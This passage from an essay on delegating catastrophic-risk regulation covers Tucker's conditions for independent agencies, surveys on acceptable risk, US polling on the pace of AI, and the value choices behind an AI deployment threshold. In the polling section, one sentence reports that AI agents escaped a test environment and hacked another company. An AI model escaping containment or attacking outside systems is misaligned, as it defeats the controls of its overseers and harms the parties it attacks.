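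So Tucker's argument requires agreement on a ranking, and enough agreement on the limit for it to survive a change of government. Baltensperger (2019), reviewing the book, describes the requirement as a high degree of support over time and across the main parties. If one party would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and the other insists on 1 in a million, whichever number the legislature picks may last only until the next election. Agreement is harder to reach on catastrophes, because people who accept a value of $10 million per death for ordinary accidents may reject it for an accident that kills thousands at once. Survey evidence can show how far the public disagrees on such questions.

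### Elections in place of agreement

Mashaw (1985), in *Prodelegation*, drew almost the opposite conclusion from disagreement. He argued that administrators should make political decisions because voters hold the president responsible for what administrators do. If Congress writes a vague mandate, people who want stricter or looser rules can elect a president who will appoint officials to make them, whereas a precise number stays in force after opinion has changed, until Congress manages to pass another law. On this view, unsettled preferences are a reason to keep the mandate vague. This fits Alesina and Tabellini's finding that politicians are the better choice when nobody is sure what society wants and flexibility matters.

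Kagan (2010) also argued that presidential control makes the bureaucracy more transparent and more responsive to the public. This defence works for agencies that the president controls, such as the EPA. But Tucker objects only to vague mandates for officials whom no president can direct or dismiss, and the defence can't justify those.

Presidential control also has drawbacks in safety policy. Voters choose a president on dozens of issues at once, and a reactor limit is unlikely to rank high among them. A president facing re-election also has the same short time horizon that made insulating regulators from politics attractive.

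Stephenson's *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (2023) poses a harder challenge for Tucker because it applies to agencies with some insulation from politicians. Stephenson points out that even if politicians match the majority's preferences on average, any one elected politician nearly always differs from them. He argues that moderate insulation therefore brings policy closer to what the majority wants.

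Suppose the median voter would have industry spend $10 million to prevent one expected death. Presidents from one party would require $4 million and presidents from the other $16 million. An agency under full presidential control is then always $6 million away from the median voter. Officials left entirely alone would require $14 million, which is $4 million away. If policy ends up halfway between the president and the officials, it alternates between $9 million and $15 million, and is only $3 million away on average. (The numbers are invented.)

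This example doesn't depend on settled preferences. Half the voters want more than $10 million and half want less, yet partial insulation still serves the median voter better than either extreme. The result does depend on officials' preferences being fairly close to the public's. If officials would require $30 million, a halfway policy would be $10 million off on average, and the president should have full control. Tucker could add that without a clear objective, voters can't easily tell how far officials' preferences are from their own. Even so, Stephenson's argument is a good reason to doubt that a disputed aim always belongs under day-to-day political control. It supports giving a nuclear regulator partial independence, like the SEC's, more than it supports giving it the independence of a central bank.

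### Agencies that work out the aim themselves

James Landis, one of the architects of the SEC, defended delegation on other grounds. In *The Administrative Process* (1938), he argued that modern industries need continuous attention from specialists, which legislatures and courts can't give. Tucker says Landis rested his case almost entirely on expertise, and gives his usual reply that experts can advise without deciding. Tucker's example is the US Congress, which couldn't agree on which military bases to close because no member wanted to lose one at home. It set up a commission to recommend a list, and in effect took the advice.

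This answers Landis on who should accept a risk, but it is less convincing on how to write the rule. Specialists who handle one application after another learn things that legislators could not have known when they passed the statute. For instance, a limit written for large reactors may make little sense for a site with twelve small ones until someone decides whether it applies to each reactor or to the whole site. If Parliament has to vote on every such question, it will either fall behind or vote on things it doesn't understand. However, officials cannot learn from specialist experience how many deaths cheap electricity is worth.

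In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), the philosopher Henry Richardson rejects the idea that the public settles the ends of policy and officials then find the means. He argues that people often work out what they want only when they see what the options involve, so an agency with a vague mandate can't avoid reasoning about ends. To keep officials from simply imposing their own view, he proposes that they reason in public, with citizens taking part and elected politicians keeping ultimate control.

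The EPA is required to set air standards with an "adequate margin of safety". Suppose its scientists find that one further cut in a pollutant would protect only people with severe asthma, at great expense. Legislators may never have considered whether the margin should cover this group, and most voters won't have either, so the agency has no settled preference to follow. Somebody has to form one, and in Richardson's view the agency should put the question to the public, hear objections and explain its answer.

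An agency may even do this more openly than a legislature would. According to Legal Planet's *The Misleading Argument Against Delegation* (2016), Congress can legislate on anything within its constitutional powers without giving reasons or evidence, while agencies have far less freedom. Published reasons give critics of a standard something to challenge, which they may not have when the number comes from a bargain between party leaders.

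Richardson's approach works best for new hazards, about which the public has no view yet. It works less well when people still disagree after debating the issue. If an independent agency decides, the losing side has had a hearing but has nobody to vote against, whereas in a legislature it could campaign to reverse the vote. Participants may also be unrepresentative, since a reactor company can pay staff to answer every consultation, while the future victims of an accident don't know that they will be harmed.

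Richardson also can't easily borrow Mashaw's answer and rely on the president. Seidenfeld (2018), in *The Role of Politics in a Deliberative Model of the Administrative State*, reports that scholars who defend agencies as places for public deliberation have had difficulty fitting democratic politics into their models. He also criticises presidential control for failing to serve deliberation. If the president can dictate the result, deliberation is pointless, but if the president can't, voters lose the check that Mashaw relies on.

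Tucker accepts part of Richardson's premise. He doesn't think politics and administration divide neatly, and he thinks only politics can determine what counts as political. He also wants independent agencies to publish research on the social costs of the harms they fight, to help the public form a view. But he disagrees with Richardson about who should make the final decision on ends. Tucker would have an independent agency inform the debate and the legislature decide.

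### The trouble with strict conditions

Vague mandates are normal. Besides the EPA's margin of safety and the NRC's "adequate protection", Tucker lists an energy commission that must keep charges "just and reasonable" and a communications commission that must serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority has three operational objectives, and Parliament has given it no weights for trading them off. If agencies could exist only with a clear aim and settled public support, most safety regulators would have to close.

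A review in The American Interest calls Tucker's conditions "demanding and perhaps rarely satisfied". Money and Banking is sympathetic to the conditions but finds that the Federal Reserve's work on financial stability doesn't fit them well, partly because Congress never quantified the stability it wanted. It still considers the case for independence compelling.

Tucker replies that the conditions apply only to independent agencies. He calls it "sensible" to leave a task under political control if it can't meet them. If a task could meet them but the mandate is too vague, the agency has a legitimacy problem that the legislature can fix. On this view, the EPA may keep its vague mandate because it answers to the president. The NRC was harder to defend because it had both a vague mandate and some independence. Congress could have written a clearer limit, but instead the White House has taken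 more control.

France has applied conditions of this kind without abolishing regulation. After a critical report from its Senate, the National Assembly passed a framework law that set out when an agency may be independent. Tucker recalls that five or six agencies then lost their independence because they didn't qualify. According to the reviewer in The American Interest, Tucker doesn't mean his own list of conditions as an absolute bar to delegation. He knows that legislatures will keep delegating, and wants to influence how they do it.

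The reply is harder to accept for catastrophic risk than for most subjects. Tucker admits that ministers may sometimes make worse policy than an independent agency would, at least in the short run, but he prefers this to having an agency that Parliament has no time to oversee. That is reasonable for broadcasting policy, because a later government can repair the mistakes, but the harm is much greater if a minister's short-run mistake could be to license a reactor that melts down. Unsettled preferences make it harder to justify solving the commitment problem with an independent agency, but the problem remains for this kind of decision.

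Tucker's other solution is for the legislature to settle the aim by a vote after public debate. Waiting for agreement to form can be painful. By the late 1970s, US polls ranked inflation among the things voters were most fed up with, and Tucker thinks this allowed Paul Volcker, the chair of the Federal Reserve, to bring it down. Voters had learned what they wanted by living through years of high inflation. They can't safely learn how much catastrophic risk they will accept in the same way, so a debate and a vote are better than waiting, even if the majority is small.

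A vote immediately gives an agency an objective that outsiders can monitor, but that objective is credible only if people expect the result to last. British governments have rewritten the objectives of the energy regulator, Ofgem, quite often, and Tucker says this rather undermines the point of delegating. A company deciding whether to pay for extra safety work on a reactor that will run for decades gains little from knowing a limit that the next parliament may change.

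But the losing side doesn't have to agree before power is delegated. In 1997 the Conservatives voted against making the Bank of England independent, and one of their leading spokesmen said the change violated the country's democratic values. Eddie George, then the Bank's governor, believed that independence would not be secure until a Conservative government had taken office and left it in place, which the next one did.

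## Does the public have settled preferences about catastrophic risk?

Tucker's argument requires voters to rank safety against a technology's benefits and to agree roughly on a limit that would survive a change of government. Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk* describes the acceptable level of risk as perhaps the most widely sought quantity in managing hazardous technologies. Researchers have tried both inferring it from people's behavior and asking them directly.

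### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to work out acceptable risk from accident statistics. He assumed that society had used trial and error to find a nearly ideal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities, so the risks people ran would show which risks they accepted. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria*, he measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure and benefit as a yearly average per person.

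*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, summarises Chauncey Starr's findings. The risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit. For the same benefit, they also accept about 1,000 times more risk from something they choose, such as skiing, than from something imposed on them, such as food preservatives. Since 10³ is 1,000, an imposed activity would need about ten times the benefit of a chosen one for people to accept the same risk.

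Starr's method needs a long accident record, so it can't help with a new type of AI model. It also treats whatever people put up with as what they want. A family living downwind of a reactor may stay because it can't afford to move.

### Asking people directly

For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and three colleagues instead asked people to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. They recruited 76 participants through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. Some rated risks and others rated benefits. Participants gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item they considered twice as risky or beneficial as the lowest scored 20.

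Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer or riskier the activity should be. The researchers divided the perceived risk by this factor to get an acceptable level. If an activity scored 60 for risk and people wanted it three times safer, its acceptable level was 20.

Participants wanted more safety in half of their judgments, found the risk acceptable in 40%, and thought it could be higher in 10%. This contradicts Starr's assumption that existing levels of risk are the ones people want.

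The survey partly supported Starr's finding about benefits, since people tended to accept more risk from more beneficial activities, though the correlations were only 0.31 and 0.42. Starr had singled out choice, but Slovic and colleagues found that familiarity, control, fairness, scientific knowledge and the potential for catastrophe mattered too. Most of these characteristics fell into two groups: how much dread a hazard evoked and how well people thought it was understood. People wanted stricter regulation of hazards that evoked more dread.

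Nuclear power shows the pattern. In a later repeat of the survey, participants gave it the highest dread score of all 30 items, 5.3 out of 7, compared with 2.6 for motor vehicles. They also thought personal skill or care would protect someone far less from a reactor accident than from a car crash.

Slovic and colleagues report that laypeople's estimates of annual deaths are fairly close to technical estimates, so dread isn't simply ignorance of the death toll. When the same people judge "risk", they also consider factors such as the threat to future generations, while experts mostly go by annual deaths. *Risk within reason* is more critical of the public's priorities and argues that society overreacts to unlikely but striking dangers and neglects cars and diet. A legislature could reasonably give extra weight to unfairness or irreversibility but has less reason to do so for whatever was on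 the news, and a dread score doesn't distinguish between these sources of concern.

Dread also makes it hard to put a single value on a death. Some analysts have proposed counting an accident that kills *N* people as *N*^*a*, with *a* above 1 so that each death counts for more in a larger accident. If *a* is 1.2, one accident with 1,000 deaths counts about as much as 4,000 accidents with one death each. Slovic and colleagues doubted that any such formula could work. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor caused no immediate deaths, yet it changed the American nuclear industry, partly because people took it as a warning of worse to come.

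### The same survey 35 years later

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 survey as closely as they could. In 2013 they paid 83 Americans $3 each to complete it online and kept the answers of the 75 who had clearly read the instructions. The risk rankings had hardly changed. The correlation between the two surveys was 0.83 for risks and 0.91 for benefits.

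Views on which risks were acceptable had changed much more:

| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that an activity should be safer | 50% | 26% |
| Judgments that its risk was acceptable | 40% | 66% |
| Correlation between perceived risk and the safety increase people wanted | 0.66 to 0.75 | 0.19 to 0.25 |
| Agreement between participants on that increase (0 is none, 1 is complete) | 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.28 |

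Some of this change may reflect real improvements in safety, since smoking rates, for example, had nearly halved. The samples also differed, and members of one civic organisation are likely to agree more than strangers recruited online. But even without the comparison, a regulator would find the 2013 answers hard to use. Participants who had first rated the risks wanted nuclear power to be 2.5 times safer and skiing 12 times safer. They gave handguns the highest risk score but on average thought that risk acceptable.

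An average can also hide disagreement. Fox-Glassman and Weber used the geometric mean, in which answers of "ten times safer" and "ten times riskier" cancel out. If half the public held each view, the average would be the same as if everyone were content.

### Answers that depend on the question

Some psychologists argue that people often have no preference about an unfamiliar trade-off until someone asks, and then form one from the wording of the question. They call these constructed preferences.

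In the best-known experiment, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. A second group saw the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die. A regulator could conclude that the public was cautious about mass deaths or that it preferred to gamble, depending on which question it relied on.

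Scope insensitivity means people's answers barely change with the size of the harm. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay to keep migratory birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups were told the measure would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. The first group's answer implies a value of 4 cents a bird, about 90 times the value implied by the third group's.

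The survey described even the largest number as about 2% of the bird population, so participants may have regarded all three losses as small. Later surveys with clearer descriptions have often found that people will pay more to prevent more harm. Still, catastrophic risk combines very small probabilities with very large losses, and few people have practice judging either. If people would give the same answer for a 1 in 10,000 chance and a 1 in a million chance, a legislature can't use that answer to choose between the two.

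Question order doesn't always change people's answers. In the 2013 risk survey, people who had just thought about benefits wanted about as much extra safety overall as people who had just thought about risks. So the evidence does not show that every stated preference is just a product of how the question was worded.

### Measuring what patients will accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has measured how people trade off benefit against the risk of death, and has used the result. Its study, which Martin Ho and colleagues published in 2015, surveyed 540 American adults with obesity about weight-loss devices. Participants chose between hypothetical devices that differed in weight loss, side effects, risk of death and other features, so they didn't have to name an acceptable risk of death. If someone accepts a riskier device for a 20% weight loss but not for 10%, researchers can infer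 how much benefit that person wants in return for the risk. With enough choices, they could estimate how much additional weight loss participants required to accept a given increase in risk.

A tool based on the results gives the highest risk of death patients would accept for a given weight loss, or the smallest weight loss they would accept for a given risk. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death to lose about 10% of their body weight and keep it off for five years.

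In January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that blocks nerve signals between the brain and the stomach. In the trial, patients with a working device lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, short of the 10-point target. The FDA said it had also considered a survey showing that some patients would accept the device's risks for the weight loss it offered.

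The patients didn't have to agree with one another, because the FDA could approve a device that suited the risk-tolerant ones and the rest could decline it. People who live near a reactor and potential victims of an AI-assisted attack can't decline the risk. Patients who have tried to lose weight also understand the benefit from experience. A similar survey about a future AI model would have to describe benefits that nobody has experienced and probabilities that experts dispute.

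### What deliberation changed in South Korea

Information and discussion can help people form a view. In 2017 the South Korean government asked a citizens' panel whether to finish two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers drew the panel from about 20,000 people they had surveyed. The 471 members who completed the process studied materials from both sides, questioned experts and met for a final weekend of discussion.

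| | First survey | Final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the reactors | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| Stop building them | 27.6% | 40.5% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | Not offered |

The government accepted the result and construction resumed. Both sides gained support, and their combined gains equal the share who were undecided at the start, so the totals are consistent with undecided people making up their minds. They don't show that many opponents changed sides. A 53% majority also wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run.

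So the panel held different views on the specific project and the technology as a whole, and it did not set a maximum acceptable chance of a meltdown. Forty percent still wanted to stop construction, which shows that people can understand a question well and remain divided.

### What Americans want from AI policy

Several polls have asked Americans to choose between AI safety and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

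Support for speed was higher on other questions. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later, and 23% wanted faster breakthroughs, even if that meant mistakes. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll in which the stated reason for moving fast was to stay ahead of countries like China. About 2 in 10 voters chose moving fast, and 8 in 10 chose moving carefully.

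A stronger reminder about China had more effect. America's New Majority Project asked people about the pace of AI development, had them consider the possibility of China leading the world in AI, and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. Between 9% and 33% of people favour speed, depending on the question, but more people favour caution in every case.

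Pollsters have also asked about the current pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026) give figures from February and from late May and early June. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll from September. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* provides a 2023 baseline.

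| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC (from the Los Angeles Times), September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The share saying "too fast" differed by only two points across the three 2026 polls, even though OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. But some of that consistency may be chance. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is* reports that the figure was 71% in another YouGov poll from May 2026. The 2023 baseline also depends heavily on the question asked, since a poll in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down that year.

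The polls differ on which groups are most worried. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports a 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll, but the gap in YouGov's poll was only 5 points. People under 30 were more worried than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, while younger adults in YouGov's were somewhat more content with the pace of AI development.

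Some of what people want is hard to reconcile. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but thought the United States must develop it faster than China. No American regulator can do both unless China slows down too. Support for halting AI also depends on the question. CBS News found very few people who would stop AI altogether. But *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. People may see a temporary pause as different from giving up the technology.

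Voters seem willing to let somebody else decide on AI releases, but they don't agree on who. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% supported a package of safety requirements that included approval by a government board before release. Vigers and Lall found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems, while 48% wanted the government to do it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters in a January 2026 poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

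### The question pollsters rarely ask

To set a risk threshold, a legislature would need to know what chance of catastrophe people would accept, and for what benefits. Few, if any, published surveys ask this about AI. Pollsters usually ask how likely people think a catastrophe is.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, asked participants how likely AI was to lead to human extinction "in the next decade or two", using a slider from 0% to 100% in steps of 1%. Both British nuclear limits, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, fall between 0% and 1%, so even if the survey had asked what risk was acceptable, participants could not have chosen the kind of number that safety regulators use.

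Estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI vary widely. Rethink Priorities found that Americans' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while their median estimate was about 15%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people who chose to attend an event at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70% in one evening. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%.

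The question may also influence the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in a survey of AI researchers because he thought that asking about extinction promoted the idea that AI was an existential threat.

People who say a disaster is likely don't always treat it as urgent. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll from May and June 2026 in which 27% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective. Starr's reasoning might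 suggest that the voters who expect extinction accept the risk, since they carry on as normal. But they may doubt that their vote would change anything, or may have given the pollster an answer they don't fully believe.

AI companies haven't established how much catastrophic risk the public would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for evidence that developers had consulted the public or regulators about how much risk to tolerate, and found none for at least one company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists defining acceptable risk as an unsolved problem, and includes affected members of the public among those who should work on it.

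### Preferences that AI may change

A regulator that follows public preferences assumes that those preferences exist independently of the product it regulates. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* disputes this, arguing that AI systems can shape people so deeply that identifying what a democratic public wants becomes incoherent, or at least open to manipulation. When the essay appeared, about 4 in 10 American adults got news through Facebook's algorithm, which sometimes directed users with mainstream views to groups run by conspiracy theorists.

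Technologies change what people want. Someone who buys a house 30 miles from work because they own a car will oppose a limit on driving that they might have supported before. Similarly, people whose jobs had come to depend on AI could find a risk threshold for it too strict. AI can also influence preferences more directly, because people can ask a chatbot how dangerous AI is, and the company that trained it may have a stake in the answer.

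There is little sign so far that using AI has made the American public as a whole more favourable to it. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that use had increased significantly in a year, while trust stayed low and optimism about the economic effects fell. According to Pointer, only about 21% of adults used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. However, Vigers and Lall found that people who used AI trusted it more than those who didn't, which may be because use creates trust or because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it.

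These figures can't rule out a stronger influence later. That possibility is a reason to record what people want before a product becomes part of daily life, and to ask again afterwards. If the answer has changed, the legislature can ask whether people have learned something about the risk or have become dependent on the product. The Knight Institute essay doesn't conclude that democracies should give up on regulating AI, and leaving the choice to officials would not remove the influence, since they use the same technology.

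### A preference for caution, without a limit

People clearly agree that a catastrophe would be bad, but that is the weakest sense in which their preferences could be settled. Americans have also partly ranked their priorities for AI. In every poll that made them choose between care and speed, more people chose care, and they still did so by 50% to 33% after being reminded about China.

Tucker's argument needs a firmer ranking than that. Gallup asked whether people would accept slower progress to keep safety rules, but not how much slower or for how much safety. Someone who would wait six months for an AI-designed cancer drug might not wait ten years.

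There is no evidence that the public agrees on how much benefit would justify a given number of deaths, or on a maximum acceptable risk. The maximum matters more because a legislature can regulate with a limit alone. The AI polls don't show whether voters would tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe or insist on 1 in a million. A legislature that wrote either number into law could claim public support for caution, but it would have to persuade voters that the number was right.

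## Which parts of a deployment threshold are technical, and which are political?

Polls show that Americans want caution over AI, but they don't show how much risk Americans would accept, so somebody has to choose a limit. Scientists can supply some of the inputs, but the limit also depends on choices that no amount of data would settle.

### One release, several answers

Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that would speed up medical research and save 2,000 lives. There is also a 0.1% chance that somebody will use the model to start an epidemic that kills one million people. (All these figures are invented.) The expected death toll is 0.1% of one million, or 1,000. A regulator that counts every life equally will approve the release, because the lives saved outnumber the expected deaths.

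Many people would still refuse, and one way to express their view is the *N*^*a* formula, which Slovic and colleagues doubted. If *a* is 1.2, a million deaths count as 1,000,000^1.2, or about 15.85 million. A 0.1% chance of that is a weighted loss of about 15,850, nearly eight times the benefit, so under this formula the regulator should refuse.

The break-even probability is the highest chance of disaster at which release is still worthwhile. It is 0.2% if every life counts equally and about 0.013% if the exponent *a* is 1.2. Even a slight aversion to mass death changes the decision, since any *a* above about 1.05 leads to a refusal.

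Now suppose that experts disagree about the chance of an epidemic, and their estimates range from 0.01% to 1%.

| Chance of disaster | Expected deaths | Decision if every life counts equally | Weighted loss if *a* is 1.2 | Decision with this weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | Approve | 1,585 | Approve |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Approve | 15,850 | Refuse |
| 1% | 10,000 | Refuse | 158,500 | Refuse |

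Disagreement about the facts can therefore change the answer as easily as disagreement about values. Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't avoid the problem, because the answer can depend on which average the regulator uses. If three experts estimate 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, the ordinary average is 0.37%, and the regulator should refuse even if it counts every life equally. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest estimate, is 0.1%, and the same regulator should approve.

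More research might bring the experts closer together. It could never show whether *a* should be 1 or 1.2.

### Choices that no measurement settles

Some of the case for giving extra weight to mass death is factual. An epidemic that kills a million people could also overwhelm hospitals and bring down governments, causing more deaths. But analysts can add those deaths to their estimate without changing the weight on each one. The rest of the case is the belief that a million deaths at once are worse than a million separate deaths. Dutch nuclear regulators apply a strong version of this belief. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators' limit on an accident's probability falls with the square of the death toll, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely.

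A regulator that refuses the hypothetical release because of this aversion gives up 1,000 lives on average, and the patients who die as a result could fairly ask why their deaths counted for less. A legislature could defend either position, but officials who chose an exponent themselves would be making the legislature's decision for it.

The weight given to future people can also decide the case. Suppose one such epidemic in 10,000 would end in human extinction, so the release has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it. With about eight billion people alive, this adds 800 expected deaths, bringing the total to 1,800, and the release still passes if every life counts equally. But if the regulator also counts 100 billion people who would otherwise be born later, the expected loss rises by another 10,000 and the release fails.

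The decision also depends on whether the regulator counts deaths abroad. Suppose the 2,000 patients all live in the country making the decision, which has 4% of the world's population, and an epidemic would hit every country equally hard. Even on the most pessimistic estimate, a 1% chance of disaster, only 400 of the 10,000 expected deaths would be in that country, so a regulator that counted only its own residents would approve the release. Koessler and colleagues think AI limits may need to cover harm anywhere in the world, because companies offer their models globally.

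The period over which risk is estimated also matters. A 12-month period would suit a company's yearly planning, but Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years. If the attacker in the example needed three years, a regulator that looked only 12 months ahead would expect no deaths.

Regulators also need a baseline to limit the risk that a model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each release is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the risk from models already on sale, ten releases could add a full percentage point without any of them breaking the limit.

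### When the benefit is money

The hypothetical release risks some lives to save others. But much of the benefit of AI may be higher incomes, in which case the acceptable risk depends on how much people value becoming richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models the extreme case in which the possible disaster is human extinction.

In Jones's model, society decides how many years, *T*, to use a powerful AI. During those years, consumption per person grows at an annual rate *g*, and each year carries a probability *δ* of extinction. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*). He sets the utility of death to zero, so expected welfare is proportional to e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*), where *u*(*c*) is the utility of consumption.

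One more year of use brings extra growth worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), but also an expected loss of *δ* × *u*(*c*). Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens at the consumption level *c*\* where

*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/*δ*, with *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*).

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so *v* is now about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, *g*/*δ* is 10. Society should then use the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't start.

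How soon people reach that point depends on the curvature of utility, *γ*, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. If today's consumption is 1 and *γ* is 1, *v*(*c*) is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If *γ* is 2, *v*(*c*) is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by about 57%.

Jones also considers a society that accepts a one-time risk of extinction in return for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. The last two columns of the table give the highest risk worth taking.

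| Curvature, *γ* | Years of use | Total extinction risk accepted | Highest one-time risk | Highest one-time risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the last two columns) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

An official who used a *γ* of 1 instead of 2 would accept about eight times as much risk of extinction. When *γ* is 2 or more, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption justifies only a limited risk. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, which is why the figures in the last column are much higher.

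Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up" and leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. His model is therefore no guide to how much risk a legislature should accept, but it does show that the acceptable level depends heavily on *γ*. Economists can study how people trade income against risk, and Jones notes that they mostly favour values of *γ* above 1. But the model also implies that poor people would accept bigger gambles than rich people, because they gain more from extra income. Whoever sets a single risk limit for everyone therefore has to decide whose attitude to follow.

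Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones assumed infinite consumption and a *γ* of 3, the extra weight lowered the acceptable one-time risk from 2.6% to 0.9%. When Jones also assumed that AI would halve the death rate, the extra weight raised the acceptable risk from 27% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. The model treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones says many people would see the 10% chance that everyone dies as worse, which could justify stricter limits.

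### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose a legislature has settled all these values and set the limit at a 0.2% chance of disaster. Scientists study the model and are 70% confident that the risk is below the limit. Somebody still has to decide whether 70% confidence is enough to allow deployment.

Inductive risk is the danger of reaching the wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that this risk forces scientists to make value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. How strong it needs to be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should require stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

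Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. But Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a claim about what that probability is. Scientists also make choices before they have a probability to report. In 2000 Heather Douglas described how pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat livers showed tumours, though they had all examined the same slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous than ignoring them does.

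AI testers face the same problem. Suppose an agency will restrict any model that gives usable answers to more than 15 of 100 questions about making a pathogen. A model gives 12 answers that are clearly usable and 7 that might be. Whether the agency restricts the model depends on how the testers count the doubtful answers.

One reply to Rudner is that a legislature can make the main value judgement itself by fixing the burden of proof in law. The law would need to specify both who has to prove the case and how convincing the proof must be. When the scientists are 70% confident that a model is safe, the company can release it if it only has to show that the model is probably safe, but not if it must show this with 95% confidence. If the agency has to show with 95% confidence that the model is dangerous, the release goes ahead.

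This works for the final decision, but not for every doubtful answer in a test, because no legislature could foresee them all. The agency can publish a convention in advance, such as counting every doubtful answer as usable, or the testers can report the result both with and without the doubtful answers counted as usable. Either approach lets outsiders see the effect of the judgement, even though the legislature didn't make it.

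### Using risk and capability thresholds

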